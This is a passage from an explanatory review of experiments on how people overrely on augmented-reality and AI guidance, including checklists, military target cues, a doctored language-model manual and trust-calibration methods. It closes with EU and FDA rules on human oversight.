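The case for step-by-step guidance is strongest in emergencies that any one doctor or nurse rarely meets. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (2025) reports an experiment with 24 teams, each with an anaesthetist or anaesthesia resident and a nurse. The teams went through simulations of a cardiac arrest, air in the bloodstream, an unexplained fall in blood pressure and oxygen, and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. They worked with a checklist in a HoloLens 2 headset, with a paper checklist or from memory.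 Two doctors watched the recordings and counted the critical steps each team missed.

Teams missed 29.8% of the critical steps when working from memory, 18.3% with a paper checklist and 15.1% with a checklist displayed in a headset. (The abstract misprints the figure for paper checklists as 8.32%.) Both checklists clearly helped. Paper achieved nearly four-fifths of the headset's improvement over memory, so most of the benefit came from having a checklist rather than from displaying it in a headset.

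Even that small advantage over paper is uncertain. The p-value was 0.048, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three conditions with each other. In individual scenarios, the headset was significantly better than paper only in the cardiac arrest and in the unexplained fall in blood pressure and oxygen. The doctors who scored the recordings could presumably see who was wearing a headset. Teams may also have improved as they got used to the simulator, a limitation noted in the paper.

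The anaesthetists' heart-rate patterns suggested a higher mental load with the headset than with paper or no checklist. The nurses' patterns suggested the highest load without a checklist, with no significant difference between headset and paper. Heart rate is an indirect measure of mental load, but even a modest increase could matter in a crisis, when an anaesthetist also has to watch the patient and the monitors.

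The objections to AR instructions in a factory mostly don't apply here. Clinicians don't treat malignant hyperthermia often enough to keep the steps fresh in memory, so they have less skill to lose by relying on guidance. Experts wrote and tested the steps beforehand, unlike instructions that a language model composes on the spot. The text also doesn't have to line up with the patient, so registration error can't make it wrong.

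A team that mistakes one emergency for another can follow every step of a well-tested checklist and still treat the wrong problem. The experiment measured how many steps teams missed when a suitable checklist existed. It did not test whether a list in front of their eyes would make them slower to notice that they had chosen the wrong one.

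## Experiments in which the guidance is wrong

The teams in the operating-room experiment always had a suitable checklist, and the students servicing the wind-turbine motor got spoken help whenever their manual was wrong. To find out what people do with wrong guidance, researchers have to supply some without warning anyone. They mix errors into otherwise good guidance at a known rate and work out two figures:

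overreliance rate = wrong guidance followed ÷ wrong guidance given

underreliance rate = correct guidance rejected ÷ correct guidance given

A person who follows all the guidance scores 100% on overreliance and zero on underreliance. Researchers need to measure both, because a display that made people distrust all guidance would look like an improvement if they measured only overreliance. Some experiments also leave something important out of the guidance, such as the optic nerve in the first Toronto experiment.

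Field data rarely show how often workers follow wrong guidance, because someone would have to know whether each piece of guidance was right and whether the worker followed it. Reports like those on the TruDi navigator can miss the errors that surgeons caught. Real errors also tend to occur in difficult conditions, such as poor light or shifted anatomy, when people might do badly with any guidance or none. An experimenter can spread the errors evenly over easy and hard trials, and can deliberately give volunteers wrong guidance, which a hospital could not do to surgeons.

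### Soldiers looking for hidden targets

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ran some of the early experiments of this kind for military use. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain. The display pointed out some of the targets. Its cues were right either every time or 75% of the time, and the terrain appeared at two levels of realism. The researchers set the error rate, so the results don't depend on any particular detection software.

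Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only partly reliable, this tunnelling was weaker, and people more often noticed an unexpected target that appeared together with a cued object, presumably because they had learned to look around for themselves. More reliable guidance therefore made people more likely to miss what it left out, as the perfectly aligned overlay did in simulated gallbladder surgery.

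*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) also describes 16 military personnel, half of whom steered through the terrain themselves. The three publications overlap so much that they probably describe one experiment, so their agreement shouldn't count as replication.

In another experiment by Yeh's team, soldiers saw the likely position of an enemy either on a handheld screen or as an arrow in a headset, and the cue was right 85% of the time. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports that the headset arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at something that wasn't a target. Yeh's team also found that people with headset cues detected fewer of the dangerous targets that the cues did not mark.

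Cues also differ in precision, with some marking the exact spot and others only the general area. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001), in *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, varied the precision of the cue in one experiment and the clutter on the display in another, again with a helmet display and a handheld one. Participants had to detect and identify hidden targets and give their direction while doing a second task. The journal article, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), *Head Up versus Head Down*, lists imprecision, unreliability and clutter as factors that make cues less effective. An imprecise cue is less useful, but it may do less harm when it is wrong, because it leaves people several objects to examine.

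### Arrows, maps and pictures

Warden and colleagues returned to the question with a modern AR headset. Fifty-six people each looked at a target object and then had to find it among 48 objects around a room. They searched unaided or with one of three cues:

- an arrow that kept pointing at the target however the searcher turned their head
- a minimap, which showed the room from above with the target highlighted
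- an icon, which was a picture of the target that stayed in view

For one group the cue was always right. For the other it was wrong in 17% of trials.

A simple model explains why cues save time. A person searching unaided inspects the objects one by one and finds the target, on average, halfway through:

search time = a + n × T ÷ 2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect and dismiss one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.29 seconds. A perfect arrow leaves only one object to inspect, so the search should take a + T, or about 4.9 seconds. With the arrow, search time in that experiment fell from about 10 seconds to 5. The minimap saved less, 4 seconds, because people had to match a view from above to the room in front of them. The icon saved only 1 second, because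 it showed what the target looked like but not where it was.

The term *a*, which includes the time spent confirming that the object is the right one, accounts for nearly all of the 4.9 seconds. Once an arrow has removed the search, the main way to go even faster is to check less.

In the 2023 experiment, the arrow and the minimap again beat the icon, both overall and when the cue was right. When the cue was wrong, people more often blindly followed the type of cue that had been most effective. The icon lets people check the object in front of them against a picture, an advantage that search times don't measure. People following an arrow have to rely on their memory of the target to judge whether they have found the right object.

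Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three follow-up experiments, on a wide desktop display, in an AR headset and in a moving virtual-reality scene. Participants looked for a routine target, which a cue might mark, and a less expected but more important one, which no cue ever marked. Cues improved search in all three settings, but participants tended to follow wrong ones blindly. Combining a cue for the target's general direction with one for its exact location helped most in the AR headset, where the display covers only part of the wearer's view. The combination also made participants slightly more likely to follow wrong guidance.

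The evidence on the important targets is weaker. People showed only a trend toward missing them when a cue was present, which agrees with Yeh's finding but adds little to it.

### Seeing a coffee machine through a wall

All of these cues pointed to something that a person could recognise on sight. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, whose study first appeared in 2025, tested advice that takes some working out. Their 32 participants, aged 18 to 28 and from a university community, had 20 seconds to decide which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would get them a cup soonest. They walked at an assumed 1 metre a second and waited 15 seconds for each person in the queue:

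time = distance ÷ 1 m/s + 15 s × people in the queue

A machine 60 metres away with no queue takes 60 seconds, while one 30 metres away with three people waiting takes 75, so the farther machine is the better choice. In each trial, one machine was best, two were in between and one was worst.

Participants wore an Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows the room through cameras. In one condition, it showed an "X-ray" view that drew the building's layout, the machines and life-size figures of the people queuing where they would be behind the walls. In the other, it showed the same information on a flat minimap. In half the trials, a simulated AI also recommended a machine.

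In every eight trials the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once, so it was wrong three times in eight. The researchers describe it as 75% accurate because their score gives half marks for a middling machine. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they got no feedback after their choices.

| | X-ray view | Minimap |
|---|---|---|
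| Median score without the AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Median score with the AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Overreliance, times per eight trials | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Underreliance, times per eight trials | 1.63 | 0.84 |

Overreliance here means accepting a middling or worst machine that the AI suggested. People accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions with the X-ray view and about a quarter with the minimap. With the X-ray view, they scored less than the 0.75 they would have earned by always following the AI. With the minimap, they scored higher than that, but they did equally well without the AI.

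Some of the choices that count as overreliance would have happened anyway, because a person who misjudges the distances may pick the same poor machine as the AI. Comparing scores with those from unaided trials accounts for this. With the X-ray view, the median score was 0.20 higher than in unaided trials when the AI was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong, so the advice did change decisions. With the minimap, neither difference was significant.

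Liu and colleagues conclude that the X-ray view mainly caused overreliance. They base this on a comparison with someone who picks machines at random, who would overrely 0.75 times and underrely 4.25 times in eight trials. This is an odd baseline because a random picker ignores the advice. Compared with the minimap, the X-ray view roughly doubled both overreliance and underreliance. If it had only made people trust the AI more, they should have rejected fewer good suggestions. It seems to have made them worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

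The interviews are consistent with these results. With the minimap, 22 of the 32 participants made their own choice first and then looked at the AI's. With the X-ray view, many started from the AI's suggestion. The X-ray view also hid or distorted the evidence people needed to check the advice. Some said that the figures in a queue overlapped, so they couldn't count them. Others thought a machine was close because they could see it through a wall, when the walk to it was long. Several also said they trusted the suggestion more because it looked realistic in the building.

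The one clear advantage of the X-ray view was that participants made fewer mistakes when, after choosing, they had to point to where the machine really was. For someone who has to walk to an exit in a fire, locating the right one may matter as much as choosing it.

### A language model with a doctored manual

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, studies instructions from a language model. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 and did three tasks of increasing difficulty, mixing coloured water on a bench-top rig of vessels, sensors and pumps that imitates an industrial machine. Wire cubes marked the relevant parts of the rig, the manual floated in view, and an assistant answered spoken questions aloud and in a chat window. The assistant was a working AI system, whereas the suggestions in the X-ray study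 were scripted.

Rejc names the assistant's software interface, OpenAI's Assistants API, but not the model or its version. The first study ran in August and September 2025 and the second between December 2025 and January 2026. The assistant took its answers from a copy of the manual, and for the second study the researchers put errors into that copy. The missing version therefore matters less than it might, because the wrong instructions did not come from the model's own mistakes.

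In the first study the guidance was correct. Eighteen people had the assistant and the manual, and another 18 had only the manual. Trust stayed moderate in both groups, at about 3.5 on a five-point scale. During the first task, people with the assistant looked at the manual for an average of 151 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for people without the assistant. Among those with the assistant, people who found the tasks less demanding trusted the system more, but the study can't show which led to which.

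The second study gave the assistant to 18 new participants. In the first task, three of the assistant's 16 instructions were wrong but plausible. The document was correct, and the headset showed the relevant page next to the chat window, so participants could compare the two. In the later tasks, the assistant was always right.

Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. The group followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. Eight people followed the first wrong instruction and six followed the last. Because the sample is small, the share of people who would follow at least one could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%.

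Participants who followed more wrong instructions reported more trust in the AI (ρ = 0.59, p = 0.01). In a regression, each extra point of trust was associated with following 2.2 times as many wrong instructions. Trust was still a significant predictor after Rejc added workload and other attitudes, but not after she also added experience with AI and AR, though that model had a lot of predictors for 18 people. A separate questionnaire about trust in language models predicted nothing, but answers to its items were not very consistent with one another.

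The word "predicted" could mislead here, because the trust scores in this analysis were collected after the first task, when some participants had already noticed that the assistant was wrong. Before the task, trust was similar among people who later followed wrong instructions (3.14) and those who did not (2.98). Afterwards, it had fallen to 2.92 in the first group and 2.17 in the second. It is at least as likely that spotting errors lowered trust as that low trust helped people spot errors. The larger drop in the second group could also be due to chance.

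In the eye-tracking data from all three tasks, people with more trust looked longer at the chat window and less at the manual, which Rejc interprets as less checking. But the analysis treats each person's three tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the first task, the number of wrong instructions people followed was not significantly related to how long they looked at the chat window or the manual. Those who followed wrong instructions spent slightly more time looking at the manual than those who did not (333 seconds against 289). Looking at the correct page evidently didn't stop them from following the wrong instructions. Rejc counts people as overreliant whether they never checked or checked and followed the assistant anyway, which are the two kinds of commission error that Skitka describes.

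People who followed wrong instructions also did worse on the first task, completing 69% of the steps correctly compared with 94% for the others. Part of this gap is automatic, because each wrong instruction they followed counted as an incorrect step. They followed 1.9 wrong instructions on average, which accounts for about 12 of the 25 percentage points. The rest may have arisen because one mistake spoiled later steps, or because these people were less skilled at the task to begin with.

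Trust did not recover in the second and third tasks, even though the assistant made no further errors. The thesis did not count how often people rejected correct instructions, so it can't show whether lower trust led to underreliance.

### Whether the place of the guidance matters by itself

No experiment here changed only the place where the guidance appeared. The headset arrow was tied to the object, but it was also the quickest cue to use. The X-ray view was overlaid on the building, but people also scored much lower with it than with the minimap when they had no AI. Yeh's headset cues also saved soldiers the effort of looking down at a handheld screen. Rejc's experiment had no condition without a headset.

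The arrow probably led people astray by making the guidance easy to follow, and the X-ray view by making it hard to check. Either way, following the guidance took less effort than checking it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that explains people's use of AI explanations as a similar weighing of effort against benefit. On that account, drawing guidance in place raises overreliance only when it makes following easier without making checking easier. An outline on a bracket that the fitter can see might even reduce overreliance.

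Precision fits this account, because an exact cue leaves nothing else to examine. The evidence on realism is mixed, but the two studies concern different kinds of realism. Yeh found that more realistic terrain did not directly change trust, while some of Liu's participants said that more realistic advice made them trust the AI more.

The evidence that a high workload leads people to follow wrong guidance is weaker than one might expect. In Rejc's second study, people who followed wrong instructions reported about the same workload as people who didn't. Liu's participants did say they relied on the AI because judging distances and queues in the X-ray view took effort. How hard it is to check a particular piece of advice may matter more than how demanding the whole task feels.

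People can also overrely on guidance when no graphics are overlaid on the scene. In Warden's three experiments, participants followed wrong cues on a desktop screen as well as in a headset.

Questionnaire results on trust conflict. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) tested prompts that ask people to reflect on AR instructions. All 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of chatbot text, but they did not show the same scepticism towards the AR instructions. The researchers suggest this was because the instructions seemed to be part of the task and had no visible source. In *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), people rated an AR overlay lowest for trust (a median of 4.79) and a button highest (6.00). Neither study measured whether people followed wrong guidance, so they show only that people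 don't always trust graphics overlaid on the scene.

A better test would show everyone the same cue, with the same precision, either on the object or on a panel beside it. Researchers would first make sure that people could judge the scene equally well with both displays, and then introduce errors. If people still followed more wrong cues when they appeared on the object, the cause would be the cue's placement.

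### From students to trained workers

Yeh tested soldiers on a simplified version of their job, and they still missed unexpected targets when cues were present. Pilots and endoscopists have shown related effects, so training doesn't seem to remove the problem. The size of the effect in workers is harder to judge from laboratory studies of students, because some differences between the two groups would increase it and others would reduce it.

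Trained workers know the scene, whereas Liu's team deliberately recruited people who hardly knew the building, 19 of whom (out of 32) had never been inside. An employee who walks its corridors every day would not mistake a long route for a short one. An experienced technician might find a wrong instruction implausible without opening the manual, as the surgeons in the shoulder study seem to have done when they corrected a misaligned overlay. Some of Liu's participants also said they relied on the AI because the X-ray view was new to them, and Rejc's had almost no experience with AR assistants. Practice would remove some of the reliance that comes from such inexperience.

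Workers also have more at stake than the volunteers did. A wrong choice cost Liu's participants a $0.20 bonus, and a wrong step on Rejc's rig spoiled a mixture of coloured water. People might check more carefully when a mistake could injure someone. But workers also face fatigue, interruptions and pressure to finish, while the volunteers had only one task at a time.

An assembly fitter who follows a wrong arrow often finds that the part doesn't fit, and so learns when to doubt the system. Liu's participants never found out whether the AI had been right. Their position is closer to that of a surgeon working beside an artery hidden under bone, so the X-ray result may apply better to that kind of work than to assembly.

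These experiments differ from real work most in their error rate. The guidance was wrong in between 15% and 38% of cases, because researchers need enough errors to count in an hour or so. Guidance at work is usually wrong far less often, at least where someone has tested the instructions beforehand. Warden and colleagues note, with some evidence to the contrary, that people become more likely to follow automation when it fails as the automation becomes more reliable. If so, the experiments understate how often a technician would follow a wrong arrow after a year of correct ones. Nobody in these experiments used the guidance long enough to get used to it being right.

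## Ways of keeping trust matched to accuracy

Rejc's participants never regained their trust in the assistant after it misled them. Lower trust protects workers from wrong guidance, but it also leads them to reject some correct guidance. Lee and See distinguish misuse, when people rely on automation beyond what it can do, from disuse, when they reject automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

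Lee and See divide the reasons for trusting automation into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Surgeons rarely learn whether an outline over a hidden artery was right, so they have little evidence of its performance. If they understand the process, they can still predict where the outline will be less accurate.

Hiring people who are sceptical of automation would not solve overreliance. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

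Trust explains only part of overreliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes poor monitoring and wrong decisions largely to attention, so a surgeon may know how accurate an overlay is and still be too busy drilling to check it. A remedy may therefore have to make checking easier as well as correct what people believe about the guidance.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a fitter places 1,000 parts with guidance that is right 95% of the time, so 50 placements would be wrong if the fitter followed it blindly. Checking a placement catches 90% of errors. If E is the number of errors in the guidance, H the number among the placements the fitter checks, and c the share that a check catches, then:

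errors left = E − c × H

| What the fitter does | Checks | Errors among them | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Checks 100 that the system flags as uncertain | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Checks 100 at random | 100 | 5 | 45.5 on average |

The flagged and random checks take the same effort, but the flagged ones catch 36 errors and the random ones catch 4.5, a difference due entirely to the warning signal.

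In this example, the guidance is right in 60% of the flagged cases and almost 99% of the others. A fitter who always assumes a 95% chance that it is right is calibrated on average, but trusts it far too much in the flagged cases and slightly too little in the others. To be well calibrated, the fitter's trust has to change from one placement to the next.

Checking everything looks best in the table only because the example assumes checks never do harm. Suppose a check leads the fitter to reject 2% of correct guidance and put the part in the wrong place. Checking all 1,000 cases would then add 19 errors, for a total of 24. Checking only the 100 flagged cases would add about one, for a total of 15.

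But a poor signal can make things worse. A fitter who has no flags and checks 30% of placements at random is left with 36.5 errors. If the fitter then checks only the 100 flagged placements because of the flags, those must contain more than 15 of the 50 errors for fewer to remain. If they contain only 10, 41 errors remain. People may treat the absence of a flag as a sign that all is well, just as endoscopists may when a screen shows no boxes.

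### Showing how sure the system is

A system can help workers match their trust to its accuracy by showing its confidence or its likely alignment error. The best experiment on showing confidence is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated as conditions changed. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

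An overlay may need more than one accuracy figure. *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026) describes a system that shows surgeons where cancer may remain at the edge of the tissue they have cut. In interviews, people who tried it reported a sideways misalignment of 1–2 mm at a margin near the edge of the wound, but up to 1 cm in depth at a deep margin. A single figure would be wrong in at least one of those places. A blurred band as wide as the likely error would show the difference, but a band 1 cm deep may be too imprecise to guide a cut.

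The confidence figure can also mislead, as the marker error on surgical systems can. Image-recognition software can give high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. The skin-cancer system in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows two scores, a melanoma score for how likely a mole is to be melanoma and a reliability score for how closely the image resembles familiar cases. In one example the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so a user who saw only the melanoma score would have had no reason to doubt it.

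Users also need to plan how they will respond to a warning. The F-35 pilot at Eglin knew that his helmet symbols were misaligned and still crashed. Benk and Sokol point out that deciding whether to rely on advice is a decision about how to decide, and that people often make such decisions in advance by setting a rule, which saves them effort later. A surgical team could agree before the operation to switch the overlay off if the tracked pointer is more than 2 mm off at a known landmark.

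### Showing less, or waiting until someone asks

Designers can also reduce what the overlay shows. A wire mesh hides less than a solid shape, and an overlay that appears only on request hides nothing the rest of the time. Users who wait to request it can also judge the situation themselves before the graphics influence them.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw the advice only when they asked for it, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. If a hospital lets staff choose their settings,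 they may choose the display that helps them least.

A polyp detector has to mark polyps without being asked, because a polyp may be on the screen for only a second or two. Guidance on request suits work where the target stays still, such as drilling beside an artery or fitting a bracket. Even there, it may not help people notice other things, since novices in the model-skull experiment missed the surgical clip as often with the on-demand overlay as with the always-on mesh.

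### Questions and pauses

AR instructions can also prompt the worker to think. In *From Following to Understanding*, 16 novices wearing a headset made pour-over coffee and wired a small circuit, one task with reflective prompts and one without. Three seconds after some instructions, a short question appeared underneath about whether the step was necessary, how it would affect the result, or what would change under other conditions.

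With the prompts, participants scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the task, a significant difference. They opened 54% of the extra explanations, compared with 32% without the prompts. They also succeeded at the task more often (about 95%, compared with 69%), but with so few participants that difference could be chance (p = 0.126).

Prompts also seemed to have a drawback, as people rated their understanding of the circuit task lower with them, at 3 out of 5 instead of 4. The researchers report this difference as significant, but their test paired scores from different people, since nobody wired the circuit twice. A test for separate groups gives p of about 0.10. If the drop is real, it may even be a good thing, because participants' ratings of their understanding were unrelated to their quiz scores.

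The experiment can't show whether prompts help people catch wrong guidance, because all the instructions were right. Participants trusted them almost completely, with average ratings of 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit. The experiment also can't show how much time the prompts added, because participants were thinking aloud and the researchers did not time them. Thinking aloud may have made people reflect more in both conditions.

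The wording and timing of prompts matter. In an earlier design phase with nine people, most disliked being told to pause, and one called it "a bit bossy". They also ignored questions about whether they had understood the last step. The researchers suggest that safety-critical instructions might use prompts that the user can't dismiss, but warn that a badly timed prompt could itself create a risk. A question about the next cut, for example, should wait until the current one is finished.

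Prompts may work better when they appear only to people who need them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final diagnosis, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The doctors always made their own diagnosis first, so deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not by itself prevent overreliance.

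Srinivasan and Thomason then adjusted the advice to the person's trust. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10–23% across the doctors and two groups of lay people answering science questions. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons supporting its advice, which reduced underreliance by 13–31%.

The same explanations could make decisions worse when everyone saw them all the time. Doctors' decisions were less accurate when supporting explanations were always shown. When lay people had high trust in an overconfident AI, constant counter-arguments led to worse decisions than no explanation. The researchers suspect that people stop reading such text closely once it's always there.

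A simpler method made people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer, and they relied less on wrong advice. In the constructed example, a ten-second wait on each of the 100 flagged placements would add about 17 minutes, compared with nearly three hours for all 1,000. A message telling people with low trust that the AI was thinking did not help.

These methods are hard to transfer to an operating room. The system relied on participants reporting their trust after every case, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough. The participants were also reading text on a screen, with their hands free. Having to stop between cuts to rate an outline would be another distraction for a surgeon.

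### Practice with wrong guidance, and with none

Organisations can tell people about a system's limits or let them experience its failures. The evidence for telling them is weak. Ventura and colleagues gave each of 418 British adults one of five introductions to a skin-cancer AI, then showed them 15 of its predictions. One introduction explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a mole could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this warning affected how well people's case-by-case judgements matched the system's performance, and for trust, it differed significantly from a minimal introduction in three of six comparisons. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no reliable difference.

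Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. But the participants never learned whether a prediction had been right, so they had little to calibrate against, and the statistical models meant to track calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates. The result is better evidence about experience without feedback than about experience in general. Surgeons who work with an outline over bone don't get that feedback either.

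Their finding that the set of cases mattered more than the introduction is also less informative than it sounds, because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Even if everyone rated the system at about 70%, this distance would vary from set to set because the system's performance varied. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance, but only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

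Experiencing an aid's failures during training seems to reduce overreliance more than hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. One group met some wrong diagnoses during training, and the other was only told that the aid could fail. The first group checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

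The simplest argument for failure training is that real failures are too rare to learn from. If guidance is wrong once in 1,000 placements and a fitter makes 20 a day, the fitter will encounter about one error every ten weeks, and may not notice it. Airport security software works around this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and showing the screener at once whether they caught them. Trainers could not show a surgeon a false artery during a real operation, but they could in a simulator. A simulator could also have shown the Eglin pilot a misaligned display before he encountered one at night.

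Failure training can make people trust guidance too little, as Rejc's participants suggest. Trainees should therefore see the guidance work as well as fail, and learn which conditions make it fail. For example, a surgeon who practises with an outline that slides after the patient's head moves learns to recheck it after movement. Learning only that outlines are sometimes wrong may lead a surgeon to distrust all of them equally, which is no better calibrated than overreliance.

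Checking guidance also requires the skill to work without it, and that skill needs practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Practice without the aid should therefore include navigating and spotting faults as well as handling the controls.

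In pooled trials, AI software for polyp detection raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. If that gain holds in routine work, a clinic that switched the software off for one colonoscopy in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000, but it would learn how well its endoscopists manage without help. The Polish and Japanese results conflict, so it is unknown whether such a schedule preserves their skill.

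### A second reference

Comparing two sources that fail for different reasons can reveal errors in either. Suppose the fitter has a second source for the 1,000 placements that is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first. On average, the two will disagree on about 95 placements, which will include 47.5 of the guidance's 50 errors. If the fitter checks only the disagreements, about seven errors will remain, half as many as with the flags. A second source can therefore provide the warning signal without the system having to detect its own errors.

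The calculation depends on the sources having independent errors. An artery outline and an instrument marker that use the same registration will shift together, so their agreement doesn't show that the registration is accurate. An ultrasound image taken during the operation, or a landmark that the surgeon can see and touch, doesn't share that registration error. Endoscopists who do their own search and treat the AI's box as a backup use their own eyes as the independent reference, which works only as long as they really search.

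Most of Rejc's participants followed a wrong instruction even though the correct page of the manual was beside it, so having a second reference within reach is not enough. A system that compares the two sources and marks any mismatch would spare people from having to compare them. A colleague can also serve as the second reference, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Two people looking at the same overlay are exposed to the same errors, so the second person should preferably look at something else.

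The main drawbacks are extra time and false alarms. In about half of the 95 disagreements, the guidance is right and the second source is wrong, so the fitter needs a good way to settle them.

### Showing what the software looked at

Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether to trust a particular piece of advice. For software that recognises objects in pictures, a common explanation is a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) used a headset to show the heatmap on the real objects instead of on a desktop screen.

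They give the example of a technician inspecting a circuit board for a missing battery. If the colour falls on the empty battery holder, the software is using the right part of the image. If it falls on a loose battery lying beside the board, the software may have learned that a loose battery means a missing one, and could fail when the bench is tidy. The technician can walk around the board and see whether the highlighted area changes.

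Sixteen people with AI experience used this AR system to inspect a detector that sometimes failed to recognise groceries. They also inspected heatmaps on recorded pictures, shown flat in the same headset. They found the AR version more engaging but more work, with an average workload of 8.0 compared with 6.2 for the flat pictures. Trust did not differ significantly between the two (3.59 and 3.72 out of 5).

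The researchers collected questionnaires and interviews but did not test whether people accepted the detector's mistakes, so their results are of little use to a buyer concerned about overreliance. The users were also specialists who knew how to read a heatmap. In an earlier trial with six people, some said they trusted the detector more because they now understood when it failed, while one trusted it less after seeing background objects confuse it. Either reaction could be well calibrated, but confirming that would require a test with known errors.

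The other evidence on overlays also suggests a practical problem with the heatmap, which puts another bright layer over the object and competes for attention with whatever the worker is meant to inspect. It seems better suited to testing a detector before a factory installs it than to guiding someone during a repair.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The article does not require anyone to measure how often users follow wrong output.

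As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest.

Much of the guidance in the older experiments would fall outside Article 14. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as scripted assembly instructions, and Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law.

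Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so polyp detectors remain devices that need the agency's authorisation.

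In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, instead of testing the model alone. The principles are not binding, and the public summary of TruDi's 2023 clearance lists no test of what surgeons do when the display is wrong.
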